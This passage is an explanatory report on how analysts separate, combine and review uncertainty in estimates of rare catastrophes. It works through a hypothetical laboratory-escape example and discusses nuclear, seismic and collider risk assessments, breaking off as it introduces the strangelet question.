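# Uncertainty in catastrophic-risk estimates: how it is separated, documented, calibrated and reviewed

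## What a risk estimate is and where its uncertainty comes from

A risk estimate puts a number on something bad that may happen, such as a reactor core melting or a dangerous microbe escaping from a laboratory. Governments and companies use these estimates to decide what to build, where to build it and how much to spend on safeguards. Analysts can estimate the risk of common accidents by counting past ones. Rare and very harmful events have too few past cases for this, so analysts combine estimates of smaller parts of the problem, some of which are guesses. They try to keep the sources of uncertainty separate because reducing one may not reduce another. For example, a larger sample can make a failure rate more precise, but it will not reveal an accident that nobody thought to analyse.

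### Risk as a list of scenarios

Engineers commonly take their definition of risk from two analysts, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? They called each possible course of events a scenario, and wrote the answers for scenario number *i* as a triplet: the scenario *s*ᵢ, its probability *p*ᵢ and its damage *x*ᵢ. The risk is then the whole set:

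R = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, N

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted this definition, according to a 2021 NRC staff talk, and Paté-Cornell (2025) still starts from it when describing quantitative risk analysis.

Risk requires a possible loss as well as uncertainty. An heir who does not know whether an estate is worth one million dollars or two is uncertain but faces no risk. Risk also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick recalled a case in Los Angeles in which someone put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said it was safe to reach inside, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed, though neither would have reasoned badly. Kaplan and Garrick argued that two observers with identical evidence should arrive at the same risk, but real assessors seldom have identical evidence.

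### A laboratory accident, step by step

A hypothetical laboratory works with a virus that can spread between people. About once in a hundred years, a container breaks and fills the sealed room with infectious droplets. When that happens, the barrier between the room and the outside fails 1 time in 100. When the virus gets out, it spreads through the population 1 time in 100. Multiplying the three numbers gives a chance of about 1 in a million of an outbreak in each year of operation.

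Analysts draw such a chain as an event tree. It begins with a single initiating event, here the broken container, and runs forward in time, splitting wherever a safeguard can hold or fail. University of Idaho's *Event trees*, a chapter in an open textbook, recommends the tool above all for systems with several safeguards. The laboratory's tree has three end points, with harms that are also invented:

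| Scenario | Frequency per year | Harm | Frequency of this harm or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container breaks, barrier holds | 0.0099 | Clean-up only | 0.01 |
| Virus escapes but does not spread | 0.000099 | 1 death | 0.0001 |
| Virus escapes and spreads | 0.000001 | 10,000 deaths | 0.000001 |

Plotting the last column against the harm gives what Kaplan and Garrick called a risk curve. They preferred the curve to the more familiar formula, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives as probability multiplied by consequences. Multiplying the two loses information. In the laboratory, the outbreak contributes 10,000 deaths times one in a million, or 0.01 expected deaths a year. A workshop where one person dies in a fall every century has the same expected toll. Kaplan and Garrick called the formula misleading because it equates risks like these, which few people would regard as the same.

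If the laboratory has no record of its own, analysts can estimate the 1 in 100 chance of barrier failure with a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of smaller faults that would produce it. Suppose the barrier fails if both of its air filters leak or if the door seal gives way. Each filter leaks 1 time in 20, so both leak 1 time in 400, or 0.25%. If the seal fails in 0.75% of cases, the total is almost exactly 1%.

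That calculation assumes that the filters fail independently. If one technician fitted both of them wrongly, they would tend to leak together, and the chance that both leak could rise from 1 in 400 towards 1 in 20. The barrier would then fail in nearly 6% of cases. The NRC glossary of risk terms calls this a common-cause failure, in which two or more components fail from a single shared cause, and lists a common manufacturer, environment or maintenance as typical examples of such causes.

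Event trees and fault trees together form the core of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which the NRC first applied to nuclear plants in the 1970s. The commission's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes how uncertainty grows along the chain. Estimates of how often a reactor core is damaged have relatively small uncertainties, because engineers understand the protective systems well. Estimates of how much radioactive material then escapes are less precise, and estimates of the resulting illness and economic loss are the least certain, because they depend on conditions such as the wind. The same pattern applies to the laboratory, whose staff probably know a good deal about broken containers but very little about whether an escaped virus would take hold in a city.

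### Three layers of uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the numbers in the tree. The chance of spread after a release might be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, and the tree would have the same structure.

Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the form of the calculation. Two models of the virus can both assume that an infected person infects two others on average. In one, everybody infects exactly two people, so a single escaped case always starts an outbreak. In the other, one person in ten infects twenty and the rest infect nobody, so the chain stops at the first case nine times out of ten. An analyst who knew the average exactly but used the wrong model could still be badly wrong about the chance of an outbreak.

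Scenario uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the list of pathways is complete. For example, a worker might catch the virus without noticing and carry it home even though the filters and door seals all work. If the analysts left that pathway out, it adds nothing to the estimated total risk, however carefully they chose their other numbers. The term for this in nuclear guidance is completeness uncertainty.

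The division into scenario, model and parameter uncertainty comes from exposure assessment, the study of how much of a chemical people breathe, eat or touch. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out the three categories in 1992, and EPA (2015) repeats them in a summary of its exposure handbook. The scenario category covers any missing information that an assessor needs to define the exposure fully, including a forgotten pathway. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the same grouping in *Uncertainty and Data Quality in Exposure Assessment* (2008), and Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) still uses it to organize its *Guidance on uncertainty analysis in exposure assessment*.

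Early critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 assessment of American nuclear plants, argued that its analysis could not be trusted because it covered a finite number of scenarios when the possible ones are infinite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They proposed adding an "other" category for every scenario that nobody has thought of, and giving it a probability as well. This makes the omission visible, but whether the probability can be defended is less clear and depends on how much can be learned from a record without accidents.

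Walker, Harremoës and colleagues (2003) proposed a different scheme in *Defining Uncertainty* to give analysts advising on policy a common vocabulary. They describe each uncertainty along three dimensions. Its *location* is where it enters the analysis: the context (what the analysts included in the problem and what they left out), the model, the inputs or the parameters. Uncertainties from all of these accumulate in the outcome. Its *level* is how far it lies from full knowledge, ranging from statistical uncertainty, where probabilities make sense, through scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance to total ignorance. Its *nature* is whether it comes from imperfect knowledge or from variability in the world.

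Under this scheme, the uncertainty in a well-measured leak rate for the filters is located in the parameters, and its level is statistical. The possibility that a worker carries the virus home is located in the context, and its level is total ignorance until somebody thinks of it. The extra detail is useful because it separates where an uncertainty arises from how severe it is. For example, uncertainty about a model's structure may be mild enough to describe with statistics, or so severe that nobody can say which models to consider.

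EPA and WHO use "scenario uncertainty" to name a source of doubt, whereas Walker and colleagues use it to name a level of doubt, at which analysts can describe a range of possible outcomes but cannot attach probabilities to them. From here on, this report uses the term in the EPA sense, to mean doubt about whether the set of scenarios is right and complete.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Engineers use the terms aleatory and epistemic for the distinction that Walker and colleagues call the nature of an uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is variation that the analyst treats as chance, like the roll of a die. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, which more study could in principle reduce. EPA's *Exposure Factors Handbook* (2011) uses the example of how much water people drink. The amount differs from person to person, and research can describe that variation better but can't remove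 it. Uncertainty about the true average is epistemic, and a bigger survey would reduce it.

Most real quantities involve both kinds of uncertainty. Refsgaard, van der Sluijs and colleagues (2007), in *Uncertainty in the environmental modelling process*, give the example of the hundred-year flood at a given site. Longer river records and a better understanding of the catchment would narrow the estimate of the flood's size. Even with perfect records, the weather would remain unpredictable, so perfect knowledge would mean a perfect description of the variability.

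Kaplan and Garrick made the same distinction in a second, fuller version of their definition. They used *frequency* for how often something would happen over many repetitions, and *probability* for a person's degree of confidence. Because an analyst does not know the frequency of outbreaks from the laboratory, they assign probabilities to the possible frequencies. The single risk curve then becomes a family of curves, from which the analyst might conclude with 90% confidence that outbreaks with at least 10,000 deaths happen no more often than once in 100,000 years. This is more informative than "1 in a million", which does not include how confident the analyst is in the estimate.

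The split can change the estimate as well as its wording. Suppose that ten laboratories each have a broken container, and that each laboratory's filter has a 1% chance of failing to prevent a release. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one release is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. If instead all the filters came from one batch, and there is a 1% chance that the whole batch is defective, the probability of any release drops to 1%, but all ten laboratories would have a release if the batch were defective. The expected number of releases is 0.1 in both cases.

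The line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is partly the analyst's choice. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not. For example, uncertainty about whether a filter is defective is epistemic for a buyer who can test it and aleatory for one who cannot. The National Research Council's review of a leading earthquake-hazard method, in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, nonetheless identifies treating the two separately as fundamental to that method. A report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) acknowledges that the ambiguity is well recognised in PRA and mentions the opinion that it is unimportant so long as it does not affect what decision-makers learn from the study. That seems reasonable for a single decision, though someone has to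 try both classifications to find out whether the choice affects what they learn.

Uncertainty can move between parameter, model and scenario when analysts change the model. If an analyst adds a branch for the worker who goes home infected, a missing scenario becomes a parameter with an uncertain value. If an analyst replaces the 1 in 100 chance of spread with a simulation of who meets whom, uncertainty about that parameter becomes uncertainty about the simulation's structure and its many new inputs. Walker and colleagues note that structural uncertainty tends to dominate in a simple model that fits reality poorly, while a complicated model may fit past data very well but leave its parameters poorly determined. The division into three layers therefore applies to a particular version of a model. An assessor who revises the model without revising the list of uncertainties can easily count one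 of them twice or omit it.

### Why rare harms are a special case

What Is Nuclear's *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* points out that cars crash every day and anyone can count the results, but serious reactor accidents are too rare for that. The laboratory in the example has the same problem. A thousand such laboratories would together have about ten broken containers a year, which is plenty to study, but only about one release every ten years and one outbreak every thousand years. Each step has a hundredth as much data as the one before, so there is least data on outbreaks, which matter most.

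A record without outbreaks is only weak evidence that the outbreak rate is very low. If outbreaks arrive at random at a steady rate φ, the probability of seeing none in T laboratory-years is e^(−φT). Suppose the thousand laboratories run for a century without an outbreak, so that T is 100,000. The probability of this record is 90% at the claimed rate of one in a million per laboratory-year, and still 37% at a rate ten times higher. The record would therefore favour the lower rate by only about two and a half to one. The same arithmetic applies to the "other" category. Kaplan and Garrick proposed to estimate its frequency with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, using the fact that no unlisted scenario had yet occurred. That evidence is legitimate, but it is weak for very small frequencies, so the estimate stays close to what the analyst believed beforehand.

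Risk estimates for new technologies rest on even less evidence. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) applies the scenario, likelihood and consequence definition to artificial intelligence. It attributes much of the uncertainty to the lack of historical data and to training that produces systems whose inner workings their developers cannot fully explain.

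Where evidence is missing, risk estimates rely on judgement. Expert elicitation is a formal procedure for obtaining that judgement. An organiser asks specialists precisely worded questions, records their answers as probabilities or ranges, and combines them by a stated rule. The formal procedure makes the answers easier to inspect and compare, but it cannot supply knowledge that the specialists lack.

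To be useful, probabilities should also be well calibrated, meaning that they match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them occur. Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with the weather every day. Someone who puts the yearly chance of an outbreak from a laboratory at 1 in a million can't check that estimate in the same way, because even if the true figure were 1 in 10,000, the next thirty years would almost certainly pass without an outbreak.

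## Combining parameter, model and scenario uncertainty

An analyst can carry all three layers of uncertainty through a calculation, but many decisions need only a much simpler treatment. Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, set out six levels of treatment, numbered 0 to 5. Abrahamsson (2002), in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*, matched each level to the mathematical methods that can carry it out.

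At level 0 the analyst only identifies a hazard, such as the possibility that the laboratory's virus escapes. That is enough if removing the hazard is cheap, or if policy tolerates no risk of that kind. At level 1 the analyst considers the worst case without estimating how likely it is. Abrahamsson thought this was rarely useful, because someone can always imagine a less likely event with a worse result.

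Level 2 uses a plausible upper bound instead, and Abrahamsson calls it by far the most common approach in many engineering disciplines. Fire engineers, for example, design public buildings against a severe but credible fire. If each of the laboratory's three steps (container breaks, barrier fails, virus spreads) could plausibly be three times as likely as the estimated 1 in 100, the upper bound is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03, or 27 outbreaks per million years of operation instead of 1. (All the laboratory's frequencies below are in this unit.)

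Nobody can tell how cautious such a bound is, so comparing upper bounds may rank two risks in the wrong order. For example, a second laboratory with a frequency known to be exactly 10 per million would look safer than the first if we compared upper bounds, but it is about five times as dangerous on the average worked out below.

Level 3 is the best estimate, here 1 per million. It avoids the accumulated caution of level 2 but does not show how wrong it might be. Level 4 gives a single probability distribution of outcomes that combines chance and lack of knowledge. Level 5 separates them and produces the family of risk curves that Kaplan and Garrick described. Paté-Cornell did not recommend level 5 for every problem. In a passage Abrahamsson quotes, she observed that managers had long made sound decisions without any such analysis, and that it helps most when the problem is complex.

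### Simulating chance and ignorance separately

Levels 4 and 5 usually use Monte Carlo simulation, which replaces algebra with repeated random draws. To draw a value for an uncertain quantity, the computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up the value at that point of the quantity's distribution. A random number of 0.5 gives the median, and 0.95 gives the 95th percentile. After thousands of draws, the results form their own distribution.

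For level 5 the analyst nests one loop of draws inside another:

1. In the outer loop, the computer draws one value for everything that is uncertain for lack of knowledge. For the laboratory it might draw 0.02 container breaks a year, a 0.006 chance that the barrier fails and a 0.015 chance of spread.
2. In the inner loop, it holds those values fixed and simulates the chance events many times, say for 10,000 separate years. In each year a container breaks or doesn't, and the barrier holds or fails.
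3. The 10,000 results make one risk curve, whose shape comes only from chance.
4. The computer goes back to step 1, draws new values and produces another curve.

The distance between the curves then represents lack of knowledge. Nested simulation takes far more computing time, however. According to Abrahamsson, an ordinary simulation takes 400 to 50,000 runs and a nested one takes the square of that, up to 2.5 billion. Rare events are especially hard to simulate. With the values in step 1, the outbreak frequency is 1.8 per million years, so 10,000 simulated years would have less than a 2% chance of containing an outbreak. For a tree as simple as the laboratory's, the analyst can skip the inner loop and multiply the three numbers.

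Separating the two loops shows how much of the spread further research could remove, even if the loops don't represent fundamentally different kinds of uncertainty. The committee behind the earthquake method that the National Academies reviewed conceded that, conceptually, there may be only one kind, which stems from lack of knowledge.

### Three uncertain numbers

Suppose each of the laboratory's three steps has a median of 1 in 100 and an error factor of 3, meaning there is a 5% chance that the true value is above 3 in 100. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, is convenient here. With this distribution, the median estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low.

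The 95th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.645 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668, and the variance is σ² = 0.446. The mean of a lognormal quantity is its median times e^(σ²/2), which here is 0.01 × 1.25 = 0.0125. The mean exceeds the median because multiplying the median by a given factor adds more than dividing it by the same factor removes.

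Multiplying the steps means adding their logarithms. If the steps are independent, the variances add as well, to 3 × 0.446 = 1.338, which gives a standard deviation of 1.157. The outbreak frequency then has:

- a median of 0.01³, or 1.0 per million
- a mean of 1.0 × e^(1.338/2), or 1.95 per million
- a 95th percentile of 1.0 × e^(1.645 × 1.157), or 6.7 per million.

The steps may not be independent. One optimistic team may have supplied all three numbers, or poor management may make breakages, leaks and late detection more common together. If the logarithms of each pair of steps have correlation ρ, the variance of the total becomes 3σ²(1 + 2ρ), and the results change as follows:

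| Correlation between steps | Median | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 15 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 7.4 | 27 |

The mean nearly quadruples across the rows, even though the best estimate and the error factors stay the same. The median also stays the same, so an analyst who reported only the median would miss the difference. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook this kind of dependence.

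A subtler dependence appears when analysts use one estimate twice. Suppose engineers tested one batch of air filters, put the median chance of a leak at 1 in 20 with an error factor of 3, and applied that estimate to both filters in the barrier. Even if the filters leak independently of each other at any given leak rate, a mistake about the rate affects both. The mean chance that both leak is 0.61%, compared with 0.39% if the analyst drew a separate value for each filter and 0.25% if the analyst used only the medians. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008), guidance from the American electricity industry's research institute, calls this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation. Analysts can easily account for it in a simulation by using the same draw for both filters.

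An older shortcut avoids simulation. The analyst multiplies the variance of each input by the square of the result's sensitivity to that input, then adds up the products. This shows immediately which input contributes most, but Abrahamsson warns that the method performs badly when uncertainties are large, and for the laboratory it gives only 60% of the true variance. Working with logarithms avoids that error and gives the same ranking for the laboratory. Each step now contributes a third of the variance. If the chance of spread had an error factor of 10, it would contribute 69%, and a study of how the virus spreads would be more useful than another test of the containers.

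### A rival model and a missing pathway

A logic tree extends the calculation to doubts about the model. It looks like an event tree, but its branches are competing models or assumptions instead of things that might happen, and each branch carries a weight for how far the analysts believe it. Earthquake analysts have used such trees since the 1980s. The arithmetic is the law of total probability:

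P(E) = Σ P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ)

Here E is the event, Hᵢ is the hypothesis that branch *i* is the right one, and P(Hᵢ) is its weight.

The rival is the transmission model in which each infected person infects exactly two others, so an escaped virus always spreads. If the first two steps each have a probability of 1 in 100, the frequency is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1, or 100 per million. If the staff give this model a weight of 0.1 and the original tree 0.9, the average is 0.9 × 1.95 + 0.1 × 100, or about 12 per million. The rival model contributes 85% of that average, although the staff think the model is probably wrong.

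Bayesian model averaging uses the same sum but revises the weights as evidence arrives. It multiplies each weight by the probability of the data under that model, then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. Suppose that similar laboratories have run for 10,000 laboratory-years without an outbreak. The probability of that record is 98% under the original tree and e^(−1), or 37%, under the rival. The rival's weight falls from 10% to 4%, and the average roughly halves, to about 6 per million. Thirty years without an outbreak at the one laboratory would leave the weights almost unchanged.

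Neither model includes a worker who catches the virus without noticing and carries it home. Suppose the staff think there is a 5% chance that an unlisted pathway of this sort exists, and that it would cause 1,000 outbreaks per million years if it did. It would operate alongside the listed pathways, so its expected contribution of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 per million years is added to theirs. The total is 62 per million years, or 6.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is about 30 times the mean of the original tree. A similar weighted sum applies when the doubt is about a whole safety argument.

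Written as a logic tree without the updated weights, the calculation has four end branches:

| Model | Unlisted pathway | Weight | Mean frequency | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.855 | 1.95 | 1.7 |
| Rival | No | 0.095 | 100 | 9.5 |
| Original | Yes | 0.045 | 1,002 | 45.1 |
| Rival | Yes | 0.005 | 1,100 | 5.5 |
| Total | | 1 | | 61.8 |

About four-fifths of the answer comes from two invented numbers, the 5% and the 1,000. Real assessments have a milder form of this problem when they add a careful estimate of one hazard to a rough, deliberately cautious estimate of another. NRC guidance permits such sums for nuclear plants but recommends giving decision-makers each contribution as well as the total, because the cautious estimates can hide the real sources of risk.

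### Which layer the spread comes from

The law of total variance divides the spread of a result between layers. If φ is the outbreak frequency and M is the model, then:

Var(φ) = E[Var(φ | M)] + Var(E[φ | M])

The first term is the average variance within the models, which comes from their parameters. The second is the variance between the models' means. In the laboratory, the original tree has a variance of 10.7 (in squared units of one per million), and the rival is fixed at 100 for now, so its variance is zero. The first term is therefore 0.9 × 10.7, or about 10, and the second is 0.9 × 0.1 × (100 − 1.95)², or about 865.

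The same rule applies to the missing pathway, which adds either nothing or 1,000. Its variance is 0.05 × 0.95 × 1,000², or 47,500. The scenario layer accounts for 98.2% of the total variance, the model layer for 1.8% and the parameters for 0.02%. Refining the three original probabilities, however thoroughly, would barely change the spread.

It is easy to read too much into such shares, because they depend on the spread assumed within each model and on the scale used. If the rival had the same relative spread as the original tree, instead of a fixed value, the variance within the two models would rise to about 2,800. The model layer would then account for only 23% of the variance that the two models produce together, down from 99%. If the rival stays fixed but logarithms replace frequencies, the parameters contribute 39% of that variance instead of 1%, because logarithms reduce the influence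 of the largest values. Analysts who report such shares should therefore state both the spread and the scale.

### When the list of models is wrong

The law of total probability holds only if exactly one branch is right, so the branches must be mutually exclusive (no two are right) and collectively exhaustive (none is missing). OpenQuake's *logic trees*, a manual page for earthquake-risk software, describes general agreement on this requirement and a debate since 2005 about what the weights mean. Bommer and Scherbaum, in *The Use and Misuse of Logic Trees in Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, doubt that real trees can meet the requirement.

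Both halves of the requirement matter in the laboratory. Suppose the staff gave the two models equal weight, for an average of 51 per million. A colleague then adds a third model that is nearly a copy of the first, and the staff give each model a third. The average falls to 35, although nobody has learned anything. Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, accordingly want weights to allow for similarity between models as well as confidence in each. (PSHA is probabilistic seismic hazard analysis, the standard way to estimate how often strong shaking will occur at a site.)

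Gaps in the list are harder to repair. *Epistemic uncertainties and natural hazard risk assessment* (Beven, Aspinall and colleagues, 2015) describes an example from the coast of north-east Japan. Engineers there relied on a published relationship that predicted the largest possible earthquake from the age of the sinking ocean plate and the speed at which the plates converge. It gave a maximum magnitude of 8.2, with no analysis of its uncertainty. The Tōhoku earthquake of 2011, which caused the Fukushima tsunami, was about magnitude 9. A logic tree in which every branch used that relationship could have assigned the 2011 earthquake zero probability, even if its weights were consistent.

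Musson (2012), in *On the nature of logic trees in probabilistic seismic hazard assessment*, answers that no model is ever true, so a weight should mean the probability that a model is better than the others considered. Only one model on a list can be the best, and one must be, which satisfies both conditions. The weights then satisfy the axioms, but the best model on the list may still be a bad one. If both laboratory models omit the infected worker, choosing the better one does not correct the omission.

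Marzocchi and colleagues treat the branches as a sample from a wider distribution of results that informed experts might produce, rather than interpreting the weights as probabilities. In this method, which they call ensemble modelling, the analyst estimates the wider distribution from the sample, so the result can allow for values between or beyond the listed ones. But the sample must be unbiased, and models that all share an omission are a biased sample.

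Another response is to report each model's estimate separately, 2.0 per million under one and 100 per million under the other. Readers can then see the disagreement and don't have to accept anyone's weights. But they still have to decide whether to open the laboratory, and most will weight the models informally, by forming some rough view of which to believe, without recording the weights.

Probability bounds are a compromise. The analyst calculates limits that contain every distribution consistent with what is known, instead of choosing one. For example, an analyst who has no idea how the laboratory's three steps depend on one another can still bound the 95th percentile of their product. Each step has a 1.67% chance of exceeding its own 98.3rd percentile, so the chance that at least one step does is at most 5%. Multiplying those three percentiles therefore gives an upper limit of 71 per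 million, whatever the dependence. That is well above the 27 per million that full correlation gives.

Bounds reflect what is unknown but can become too wide to use. If the probability of an unlisted pathway is anywhere from 0 to 10%, and its frequency anywhere from 0 to 10,000 per million, the mean for the laboratory is between 12 and about 1,000 per million. Abrahamsson recommends probability bounds as a check on Monte Carlo results, which often depend on untested assumptions of independence. He also notes that the bounds cannot separate chance from lack of knowledge.

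Beven, Aspinall and colleagues (2018), in *Epistemic uncertainties and natural hazard risk assessment*, the second part of the same review, recommend recording the assumptions in a condition tree. It resembles a logic tree but lists what the result depends on and needs no weights. The laboratory's tree might begin with the assumption that containers will keep breaking at their past rate. It would then list the independence of the filters, the choice of transmission model, and the assumption that staff notice every infection at work. The analyst agrees the tree with experts and the people who will use the estimate, then keeps it as an audit trail so that investigators can see which condition failed after an accident.

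A condition tree does not produce a number to compare with a safety limit, so it can only complement a calculation. It also contains only the assumptions that people noticed they were making. Beven and colleagues acknowledge that opinions differed among themselves and their reviewers on whether better statistics would be enough. Their suggestions for dealing with surprises include asking experts explicitly about the unexpected and adding a margin of safety, though they admit that these involve further uncertain judgements.

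### Means or percentiles

Even when analysts agree on a logic tree, they disagree about which number to take from it. Some earthquake analysts hold that the mean is the hazard and that percentiles have no meaning. Marzocchi and colleagues reply with an example. Tim has two coins, which land heads 40% and 30% of the time. Tom has three, which land heads 70%, 70% and 80% of the time. If someone picks one of the two people at random before every toss, and then one of that person's coins at random, 54% of tosses will be heads in the long run. A logic tree instead describes a case where the same unknown coin is tossed every time, so the long-run share of heads is 30%, 40%, 70% or 80%, not 54%.

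Their point is correct, but the mean is still useful. Someone betting on a single toss should use 54% in both situations. The two situations differ when outcomes are combined over several tosses. The chance of two heads in two tosses is 29% with a new random choice each time, but 33% with the same unknown coin.

The same applies to the laboratory. For one laboratory over one year, the chance of an outbreak is the mean, 62 in a million, and the shape of the distribution behind it hardly matters. A thousand identical laboratories would average 0.062 outbreaks a year. If each had a known frequency of 62 per million, the chance of at least one outbreak in a year would be 6%. Because they share the same unknown frequency, the chance is only about 4%, but there is a 5% chance that outbreaks will occur roughly once a year until somebody finds the missing pathway. By the law of total variance, lack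 of knowledge accounts for about 0.1% of the variance in next year's outbreaks at one laboratory, but 44% across a thousand. The full distribution is therefore more useful to a regulator responsible for all of them than to the manager of a single site.

A high percentile can be a less cautious choice than the mean, even though it sounds more cautious. *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments* (Aldama-Bustos and Douglas, 2026) gives the mean and the 84th percentile as two choices for designing critical sites such as nuclear plants. For the laboratory's full distribution, the 84th percentile is 11 per million, less than a fifth of the mean. Percentiles can also change sharply when an assumption changes slightly. If the chance of an unlisted pathway rises from 4% to 6%, the 95th percentile rises from 100 to about 1,000 per million, while the mean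 rises only from 52 to 72.

The mean has the opposite weakness, since a small weight on a large number can dominate it. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas recall a 1992 comparison of two sets of American earthquake studies, which had similar medians but very different means because one had wider ranges. The higher mean is right if the wider ranges reflect real ignorance but too high if they reflect a habit of padding, and the arithmetic cannot show which is true. NRC staff warn in a paper that leaving out real ignorance may bias the mean. Later records are also a poor test of the mean. In the laboratory example, there is an 85% chance that the true frequency is far below 62 per million, so a long record would probably make the estimate look badly wrong even if every weight had been sensible.

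For decisions that compare expected losses with costs, the mean is the better guide, provided the table of contributions accompanies it. For a pass-or-fail decision against a limit, the analyst can also ask which weights would change the answer. With a limit of 10 per million, for example, and ignoring missing pathways, the laboratory passes only if the rival model deserves a weight below about 8%. If the rival model is ruled out but the unlisted pathway is counted, the laboratory passes only if the chance of that pathway is below about 0.8%. The staff may be unable to defend 10% or 5% as exact figures, but they may well be able to say whether they would go below these thresholds.

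## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

The weights in a logic tree cover only the models that analysts included, not the chance that the whole analysis is wrong because of an arithmetic error or a gap in the science behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that when a reported probability is very small, this chance can matter more than the reported probability itself.

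### A one-in-a-billion estimate

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report's authors have estimated P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), which follows from the law of total probability that logic trees also use:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not-A) P(not-A)

Suppose the authors report a 1 in a billion chance of catastrophe. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The case where the argument is sound then contributes 0.999 in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The total is just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.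 Authors who call a catastrophe impossible face the same problem, because they have shown only that it is impossible if their argument is sound.

With the same two guesses, a reported 10% would become 9.99%, a negligible change. The correction matters when the reported probability is tiny, and it is worth making only when the stakes are very high. An extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

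### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divided the argument into theory, model and calculation because they found the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty too crude for estimating P(A). The usual division leaves out unnoticed arithmetic mistakes and failures of the science on which every candidate model rests.

In a forecast of whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is Newton's or Einstein's account of gravity. The model applies the theory to the case. It specifies which bodies to include and their positions, speeds and masses, so it takes in parameter uncertainty. The calculation turns the model into a probability. A theory or model needs only to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory is strictly false but adequate for many purposes. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation,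 then:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The last factor has no condition because Ord and colleagues assume that arithmetic errors are equally likely whether or not the model is good.

NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 through a calculation failure, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 was a model failure. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because they had neglected lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. They understood the relevant theory, but their list of reactions was incomplete, like the laboratory's event tree that omitted the infected worker. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a theory failure, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

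### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for error rates that might stand in for P(not-A). One study found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a database of biomedical papers. Its statistical model estimated that the rate would be between 0.001 and 0.01 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. The retraction rate is the most relevant of the error rates because a retraction usually means that a paper's main claim has failed. It may be too low for risk reports, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. It may also be too high, because some retractions are for misconduct and physicists may make fewer errors than biomedical researchers.

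Hospitals give the wrong dose of a drug in about 1–2% of cases. Ord and colleagues inferred from this that a 0.1% chance of a mistake per simple calculation was not unreasonable for risk analysts, who have more time to check their work. The reduction from 1–2% to 0.1% is a guess. The hospital figure is also for a single dose, and a risk report can contain dozens of calculations.

A third study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. Most were rounding or transcription errors, which seldom overturn a conclusion, so 11% is probably far too high an estimate of P(not-A). None of the three studies measured how often a safety argument fails badly enough to hide a real danger. Reviews of reactor and laboratory studies are more relevant, but they concern much larger probabilities.

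### Strangelets and the survival of the Moon

Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as their test case. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to collide gold nuclei in its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). Some people feared that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Others feared vacuum decay, in which empty space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light. A third fear was that a collision might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks, which might convert all the ordinary matter it touched into strange matter.

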